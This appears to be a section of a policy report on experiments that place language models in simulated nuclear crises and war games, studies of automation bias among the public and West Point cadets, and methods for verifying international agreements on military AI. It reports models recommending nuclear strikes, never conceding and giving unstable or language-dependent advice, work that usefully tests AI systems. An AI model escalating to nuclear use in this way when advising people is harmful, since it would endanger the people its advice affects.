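Military software is secret, but outside researchers can test commercial language models in simulated crises and measure how readily people accept a machine's advice. Both kinds of experiment could help negotiators decide which uses of AI to limit if the tests resemble those uses, but often they don't. In one study, the models played heads of state, although no government proposes to give them that role. In others, members of the public and army cadets identified aircraft on a screen.

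### Models and experts in a Taiwan crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game. One of the researchers was Jacquelyn Schneider, who introduced war games to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The experts worked in 48 teams, each advising an American president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game by simulating whole teams of advisers.

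The game offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to choose to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. A model that matches experts on most actions can therefore still differ from them on those that could start a war.

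The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an "aggressive sociopath", the team's choices did not change significantly. This matters for planning because one proposed use of AI is to simulate how an adversary would react to a strike. A model that produces similar choices for pacifists and sociopaths is a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader would react.

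All three models are now old. The 2026 studies tested their successors, but not the strongest models available in December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

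Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, those used against military targets in the disputed area, featured in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may slightly overstate their use. The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a single tactical strike, so a game could be counted because of a threat alone. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the game's random accidents turned into an all-out attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

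GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it passed the nuclear threshold in one of six games and lost every game against another model. In its eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it passed the threshold every time and won six.

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made models unable to give way. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession would almost always have lost territory. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold, which rewarded crossing it, and civilian deaths did not reduce the score.

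Some of the briefings also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, both leaders read that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the state also faced the threat of destruction, so the deadline may not have caused all of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

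The simulated crises are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, but better evidence that a model's caution in one setting may not carry over to another. A military that tested a planning aid in an exercise without time pressure would learn little about the advice the aid would give when time was short.

### The same adviser in another language

AI models are more likely to advise leaders than to act as leaders themselves. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to recommend a single move to a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

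Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, usually recommended a launch in every language. Other models' recommendations depended heavily on the language. When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese runs.

Touchent then tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the question. When asked in English, Sonnet recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. The original rate was 40 per cent, so adding a single sentence telling Sonnet to reason at length in English more than doubled it.

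Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. That is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data. The experiment was also extreme. Touchent presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, and a real adviser would have to consider retaliation. Still, two allies using the same model in different languages might get different advice in the same crisis. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian, so American, Chinese and Russian negotiators cannot use the results to compare the advice their own officers would get.

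### The benchmark of August 2026

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of decisions. By their count, seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia and Pakistan, have said in some form that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The researchers still tested models because AI can influence the steps before that decision.

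Two specialists in international relations wrote the test's 151 scenarios, drawing on research on past crises and arms control, and other experts reviewed them. In each scenario, a model recommended one of a few fixed options to a named country. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed an AI system for military command. They published the scenarios and answers so others can check their work.

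The benchmark covers four kinds of decision:

| Decision | What the models recommended |
|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | A nuclear threat or strike in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers; a strike in under 2% for every model |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | Refusal in 72% of answers for GLM and 69% for Gemini; cooperation in 59% for ERNIE and 56% for GPT-5.2 |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | Usually a middle course; the strongest intervention in at most 9% |
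| Whether to acquire nuclear weapons | No, in at least 99% of answers |

A model's behavior in one kind of decision did not predict its behavior in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

The original arms-control refusals don't show that these models oppose treaties. When the researchers repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. Real negotiators usually attach conditions too. A foreign ministry might still worry about software that offers its minister only a yes or a no.

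For a negotiator, the most useful finding is that the models' answers were unstable. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something non-nuclear on others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same kind of answer again. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

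The recommendations also depended on the country the model was advising. On average, models proposed a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might reflect them. They also have no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot tell whether experts would have been more cautious or consistent.

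### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its record shows how much the design of a test matters.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader facing a nuclear-armed rival | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed final turn | All 8 games |
| Touchent | Adviser to a country that wins by launching and cannot suffer retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
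| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing among five options in many different crises | Under 2% of answers |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and Payne's count may include threats. But the gap is far too large for these differences to explain fully. A government could cite one of these studies to call GPT-5.2 restrained and another to call it reckless. An agreement that required models to pass a safety test would therefore have to specify the test in detail, and each side would have reason to prefer a test its own models passed.

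### How people use a machine's advice

None of these experiments shows whether a person would follow the model's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to AI advice. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

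People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some background, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some suggestions were correct.

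Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in because junior personnel, not senior officials, would do this kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

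The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the experiment cannot prove it. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, by which time AI was much more familiar. They had also chosen a military career, and may have been more careful even before their training began.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and take this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. The figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, and keeping a correct answer is not a sign of distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the number of easy rounds in which they should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524).

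Distrust of machines can also lead to deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification. A rule that only encouraged officers to doubt their machines could make such errors more likely.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But the Soviet satellite system reported its false alarm of 1983 with the "highest" confidence, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). An officer who had learned to rely on such labels might have found it harder to dismiss the alarm, as Petrov did.

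### Limits on recommending options

The model experiments best support limits on software that recommends what to do. A person who approves a recommendation has less control than it appears if the software might have recommended the opposite a minute later, or in another language. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight of any system that depends on modern AI to help select targets or advise on lethal force, even if a person makes the decision.

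States could agree that no language model will present a leader with a single recommended nuclear option. They could also promise to test planning aids repeatedly, under deadlines and in every language their officers use. The evidence for a complete ban on AI in planning is weaker. People can be aggressive too. In the 2024 war game, expert teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time. Militaries may also use specially trained models with their own documents and instructions, which Jensen and colleagues warn could behave differently from the commercial versions. The results also don't apply to software that only searches a library of existing plans.

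### Limits on assessing warnings

Simulations in which a language model plays a president provide almost no evidence about a program that separates missile exhaust from sunlight. The aircraft experiments are more relevant because they involve identifying an object quickly with a machine's help. They support training warning officers to judge the software and giving them the original sensor data to check its output. In the easier rounds, participants had enough information to catch the machine's mistakes and usually did.

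AI advice may influence warning officers more than it influenced the participants in the two surveys. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer may first learn of an attack from the software and so have no earlier judgement to defend. A military could require officers to record their own reading before they see the software's conclusion, but the value of such a rule is untested, because neither survey compared answering before seeing the advice with answering after.

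The surveys also left out the opposite danger, in which a system misses a real attack and nobody notices. Negotiators cannot treat the cadets' 8.3 per cent as an error rate for a command centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An officer facing a possible nuclear attack would differ in all three respects from a cadet earning a little course credit.

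### Limits on time for human review

Proposals to slow down AI-assisted decisions have the least experimental support, although they may be sensible. Payne imposed deadlines on models, not people. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants less time in some rounds, but also hid more of the aircraft in the harder ones. Participants relied more on advice when the task was harder, perhaps because they were rushed or because they could see less. Following the advice was reasonable if the aircraft's distinguishing feature was hidden.

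Negotiators can't tell from these results whether an officer needs two minutes or ten to review AI advice. Longer reviews might not help much if commanders have told their staff to accept weak evidence, because a minimum review time wouldn't change that standard. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong, and that the problem was how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

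Even a very reliable system could start a war by mistake, so the case for banning machines from launching nuclear weapons by themselves does not depend on these rates. One experiment suggests why a government might resist the ban. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the public, including about 1,060 people in Britain, to judge nuclear threats backed by either an automated system or a human leader. According to Payne, they found that automation may make a threat more believable because it leaves people less able to back down.

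The most useful experiment still to be done would put serving officers in a simulated warning centre, give some of them a false AI warning, and vary how much time they had and whether they recorded their own view before seeing it. Militaries already run exercises of this kind. If the exercises used invented software, the United States and China could compare results without showing each other a real system.

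## Why secrecy makes limits hard to agree and check

A government could prove that it was keeping a promise about its military software only by letting a rival examine systems it would rely on in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this difficulty is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Their theory is about weapons in general, but military AI has most of the features they think make agreement difficult.

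### Too little information or too much

Two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to build weapons, but few such agreements exist. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, does not fully explain this, because a government that intends to keep its word could prove it by letting inspectors in. They ask why governments refuse inspections even when they have nothing forbidden to hide.

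Arms limits may be hard to agree because inspectors learn more than they came to find out. A team looking for banned missiles on a base also sees how the base is defended and what else is there. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or by building up its own forces. If the same access exposes both the cheating and the base's weaknesses, there may be no level of inspection that meets both requirements.

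Iraq is a stark example of how secrecy makes limits hard to agree and check. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Almost all the obstructed visits were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it concealed weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The access needed to prove Iraq had disarmed would therefore also have helped the Americans remove Saddam. The two countries never reached a deal, and the United States invaded in 2003.

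### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a deal to limit some military use of AI is worth 10 to each of two states, and having no deal is worth 0. A state that cheats undetected gets 25. If the other side detects the cheating, the deal collapses and the cheat gets 0. If *p* is the chance of detection, honesty pays when

10 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 25

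so *p* must be at least 0.6, or 60 per cent.

Now suppose that any inspection this good also leaks secrets that cost the inspected state 12. The deal is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to that state, so it refuses. A gentler inspection that leaked nothing but caught only 30 per cent of cheating wouldn't help, because cheating would be worth 17.5 on average. But if engineers found a method that still caught 60 per cent and cut the cost of the leak to 4, the deal would be worth 6 and both states could accept it. (The leak costs a cheat as much as an honest state, so the 60 per cent does not change.)

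The result depends heavily on how much a state could gain by cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 50, detection would have to be at least 80 per cent likely. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. The more power a state could gain in secret, the better the inspections would have to be.

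A larger shared benefit has the opposite effect. If the deal were worth 20 to each side, detection would need to be only 20 per cent likely, and a loss of 12 from a leak would still leave 8. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial superintelligence and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that states might risk exposing some secrets for a treaty on superintelligence because they would gain so much from it. Preventing an accidental nuclear war would also be worth a great deal. But the secrets of nuclear command are unusually dangerous to reveal, since a rival that knew how launch orders travelled could try to block them at the start of an attack.

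Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many rounds. In simplified notation, a state has no reason to arm in secret if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and has a chance *λ* of succeeding in each round, and success brings a gain *G*. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The other state notices a successful attempt at once and an unsuccessful one with probability *τ*, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that cheating is detected. *S* is the total value that both sides would lose if the deal ended, and *δ*, a number below one, weights the next round slightly less than the present one. The formula implies that detection has to be better when a state can arm quickly, for example by installing new software.

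A separate condition limits how open the inspected state can safely be. The worked example treats the harm from a leak as fixed, but in the model the danger is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, inspectors could go anywhere without doing harm, and the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a good reason to look for inspection methods that leak less rather than wait for rivals to trust each other.

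### What an inspector could see of human control

If the United States and China let inspectors check their Lima promise that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an inspector in a command centre could read the procedures, count the officers on each shift and see who held the codes. During an exercise, the inspector could watch two people enter codes or turn keys before a launch order proceeded. A thorough engineer might also find a cable that let a computer bypass those two people.

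These checks would cover the final steps of a launch fairly well, but not the warning and advice that lead up to it. A screen reporting five incoming missiles looks the same whether a simple filter or a large neural network produced the report. An inspector watching the room also couldn't tell whether planning software had left out the least violent option. To find out, inspectors would need the code, the model's weights and probably examples of the sensor data. A rival could use the same material to work out which heat patterns the software ignored and how to disguise a real attack.

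Even complete access would show inspectors only the software installed that day. Technicians could load another version overnight without changing the staff or the written procedures. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it on their next visit. But armed forces have to update their software regularly, if only to fix security flaws, so the fingerprint would often change for innocent reasons. Inspectors would also learn nothing from it about a second computer in another bunker. And they would visit in peacetime, while a government might have secret orders to drop the human check once a war began.

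*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why software is poorly suited to inspection. Vaynman and Volpe assessed how easily an outsider could distinguish the military and civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy used each one.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: intrusive inspections are risky, but states need them less |
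| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone". Software that merges sensor data or ranks strike options seems to belong there, because it resembles commercial software and runs on networks that conventional forces also use. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how quickly a country can convert civilian technology to military use. Converting a factory can take long enough for foreign intelligence to notice, but a software update may take minutes.

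The same inspection could also harm one country more than another. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous for closed states, where outsiders know little and the armed forces run the inspected sites. China publishes much less about its nuclear procedures than the United States does. Equal access would therefore reveal more about China, and Beijing might consider the exchange unfair.

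### Hiding weakness, strength and bluffs

States hide military capabilities for reasons unrelated to cheating. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. A military whose much-praised targeting software failed in heavy rain would have a similar reason to keep inspectors away.

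Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may also conceal a military advantage, even at the risk of war, because an opponent who knew of it could prepare countermeasures. If American software could find China's mobile missile launchers from their tyre tracks, for example, Chinese crews who learned of it could start covering the tracks. Many advantages in AI may likewise be lost once a rival understands them, whereas a country can show a rival its warheads without making them much less destructive.

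A government might also want a rival to believe it has a capability that it lacks. AI is well suited to bluffing because outsiders cannot see what software can do. If a navy claimed that its software could track every enemy submarine, the enemy might spend billions on quieter boats. An inspection would expose the bluff, so the navy would refuse one even if it had broken no agreement.

But refusing an inspection is poor evidence of a bluff. Many people believed that Saddam kept inspectors out so that Iran would think he still had banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for this belief and a good deal against it. A government might have several motives for refusing to show its warning software, and a rival could easily misread them.

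Companies add to the secrecy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that governments have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and testing standards in their security work, while their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to say little. Even a government that buys a system may therefore be unable to answer all of an inspector's questions about it.

### Why governments wait

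Secrecy can delay an agreement even before anyone discusses inspections. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, asks why arms control usually deals with weapons that at least one side already has, even though it would be easier to give up something nobody had built. A country that leads in a technology keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals do the same, so the leader cannot tell how far behind they are. By the time the leader learns they are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is in a race it cannot win.

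A leading state would gain from an early agreement if it knew its lead would be short. Canfil therefore expects such agreements only from unusually far-sighted governments that have reason to doubt their lead will last. The evidence includes data on early agreements since 1850 and studies of weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea.

Canfil developed this question further in *The Opacity Trap* (2026), an article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House cites it for the related point that governments want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology. A defence ministry that doesn't yet know how it will use language models has little reason to give up any possible use.

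This reasoning fits the record on military AI fairly well. The Lima promise left out software for warning and planning, where neither side could easily measure the other's progress. Secrecy makes it hard for an American president to know how far behind China is in such software. A president who believed the gap was ten years would have little interest in a limit, while one who believed it was six months might want one urgently.

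Perry World House accepts that technological change, the wish for flexibility and the role of private companies are real obstacles, but considers them "frequently overstated". It argues that the pace of AI research matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it. They have to retrain people and rewrite procedures, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will take years to settle. Because much of the technology comes from companies, some of its standards and tests are already public, and negotiators could refer to those more easily than to a classified programme.

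The point about slow absorption is a good answer to the fear that any text will be out of date before governments sign it. It is less convincing for an army that already has the computers, network and trained staff, and only needs a better model. Public standards would also help negotiators write a rule, such as a minimum number of tests under realistic conditions. But a public test doesn't show whether the model a military uses in secret has passed it, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* lists testing standards among the things governments conceal. Neither argument makes it easier for the leading country to see how close its rivals are, which is the problem *Controlling Tomorrow* describes.

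### Six ways to check large-scale AI

The most detailed plans for verifying an AI agreement concern very large computing projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how states could check rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared project was what its owners said it was, and also that nobody was running an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods:

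| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Record traces of what each chip has done | The other side may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Use measurements such as power consumption to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain, and the analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
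| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a protected, private way to report cheating | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Look for cheating without the other side's help | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

With several methods in use, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. A government could falsify a chip's records, for example, but the building would still draw too much electricity. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but they acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices, and that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until research advances considerably.

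Monitoring chips is promising because so few companies can make the best ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this point, but adds that counting specialised chips would no longer be enough if researchers found a way to train advanced AI efficiently on ordinary consumer hardware. It proposes restricting such research where it threatens verification, which would be a heavy demand on civilian science.

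These methods also face the trade-off between transparency and security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because the information used to check compliance can also be used for spying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. Even reports stating only that each run followed the rules might reveal how often a laboratory started an experiment. Records of chip failures could show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in an emergency. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

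Daley thinks these problems can make each other worse. A government that fears spying supplies less data, which leaves the other government less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the second country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Doubts about seismology helped opponents of a complete nuclear test ban in much the same way.

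Daley proposes designing each check to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected country verify what the inspectors collected and kept. The INF Treaty negotiations show that this can work. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower access and on sensors that would not reveal the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Some of the secrecy around military AI may also mainly protect reputations, and political leaders could lift that secrecy at little risk.

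For AI, Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is conjecture whether such methods would work against a determined state.

### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious version of the first method in the table. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the AI chip had done, or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Inspectors would not need to see the model or the data.

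The United States and China would both have to trust the second processor, but whichever country designed it could hide a flaw that only its own intelligence agencies could exploit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries could design it together and justify every choice, which would make a flaw harder to hide. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor and the device would lock whenever the two processors' results differed, so neither country would have to trust the other's processor.

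A device that locks by mistake costs money in a commercial data centre, but in nuclear command it could stop a government from receiving a warning or sending an order. A nuclear state would also have to believe that no rival could trigger the lock during a war, and it is hard to imagine any general staff accepting this. The proposal reduces the risk that inspectors will learn secrets but adds a risk of sabotage.

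Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a cheat slips *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)*ⁿ*

With 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one is about 63 per cent, just above the level needed in the worked example. With 100 it is under 10 per cent, and with ten it is about 1 per cent. To have a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one of ten, inspectors would have to test almost 9 per cent of all the devices made. Sampling therefore works much better against a government that needs thousands of chips than against one that needs ten, though other safeguards, such as watching the factories, would improve the odds.

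### Why small military systems could escape

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for bombs with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. The ban on making material is easier to check because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and slow. The ban on building bombs is much harder to check because a small team can build them quickly at any of many military bases and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing.

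AI divides in a similar way. Training one of the most advanced models takes a large building full of chips, plus the power and cooling to run them. Once a model exists, a military can copy it and run it on far less equipment. A planning aid for a few dozen officers might need only a rack of computers in a room that already contains many others, and a drone can carry its own image-recognition software. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave such smaller activity out of their proposal, partly to avoid intruding on it. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but consider this tolerable because they are mainly concerned with the most powerful models.

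For nuclear command and autonomous weapons, small systems may matter most. A small, simple program could cause a catastrophe by mistaking sunlight for missiles. A military could also start with a model that a company had trained for civilian customers in a fully monitored data centre. The reports about the training would all be accurate but wouldn't cover what the military later did with a copy.

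Measurements of computing power also don't show who makes the decision. The same model on the same chips uses much the same electricity whether an officer studies its advice for ten minutes or approves it in ten seconds. A record of the software might show that an officer had to press a button, but not whether she understood what she was approving. Monitoring large data centres could support an agreement on how powerful AI may become, but would do little to check whether a state is keeping a promise about human control.

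### Protected whistleblowers

People who work with a system are better placed than someone reading a power meter to notice that humans no longer check its output. For example, warning officers would know if their commander had told them to stop looking at the original sensor data. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and almost ready to use. An agreement could let staff report one narrow kind of violation to a trusted body without making anything public.

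Iraq shows how valuable an inside source can be, and how dangerous it is to become one. Important parts of its weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. This was luck, since he left because of a family quarrel. He returned to Iraq the next year, and members of his clan killed him.

Whistleblowers in military AI programs would be hard to protect. A nuclear state would probably treat an officer who told a foreign body about its warning system as a traitor, even if the agreement promised protection. The systems may also have small, carefully chosen staffs, so the government could quickly work out who had talked. Anyone who knew enough to report a violation would also know other secrets that a rival's intelligence service would want. Governments could start by letting staff report violations to a domestic inspector general or a committee of legislators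 with security clearances. Foreign governments would learn little from this, but a military that wanted to break its government's promise would have to hide the violation from more people at home.

### Promises that need no inspection

Most successful arms agreements between rivals have avoided the problem by limiting things each side could already see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. Air forces were harder to limit because a country could quickly convert civilian factories and aircraft to military use. American and Soviet talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better spy satellites.

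An AI agreement could also cover only what each side can observe. It could set rules for how drones behave near foreign ships, or require states to use the AI incident channel after an error causes visible military movements. Another option is a physical measure, such as storing warheads apart from missiles. No software could then launch them until people had brought the two together, which might take hours, and a rival could watch for some of that activity by satellite. But a government that feared a surprise attack would be reluctant to wait that long to retaliate.

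Imperfect checks may be enough if cheating isn't very tempting. Coe and Vaynman use this argument to defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for close monitoring of Iran's civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Easy access to those bases could have given the United States targets to bomb, so Iran had good reason to refuse it.

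In the worked example, a government has no reason to cheat, even without inspection, if undetected cheating is worth no more than 10. The Lima promise may be close to this case, because leaders rarely want to give up the decision to start a nuclear war. The most likely exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wants a machine to retaliate if they die. Such a machine would deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, so a government that built one as a deterrent would have a reason to reveal it.

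Software that interprets warnings or ranks strike options could save a military time whether or not its rivals knew about it. A government would therefore have reason to cheat on a promise to restrict the software, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing.
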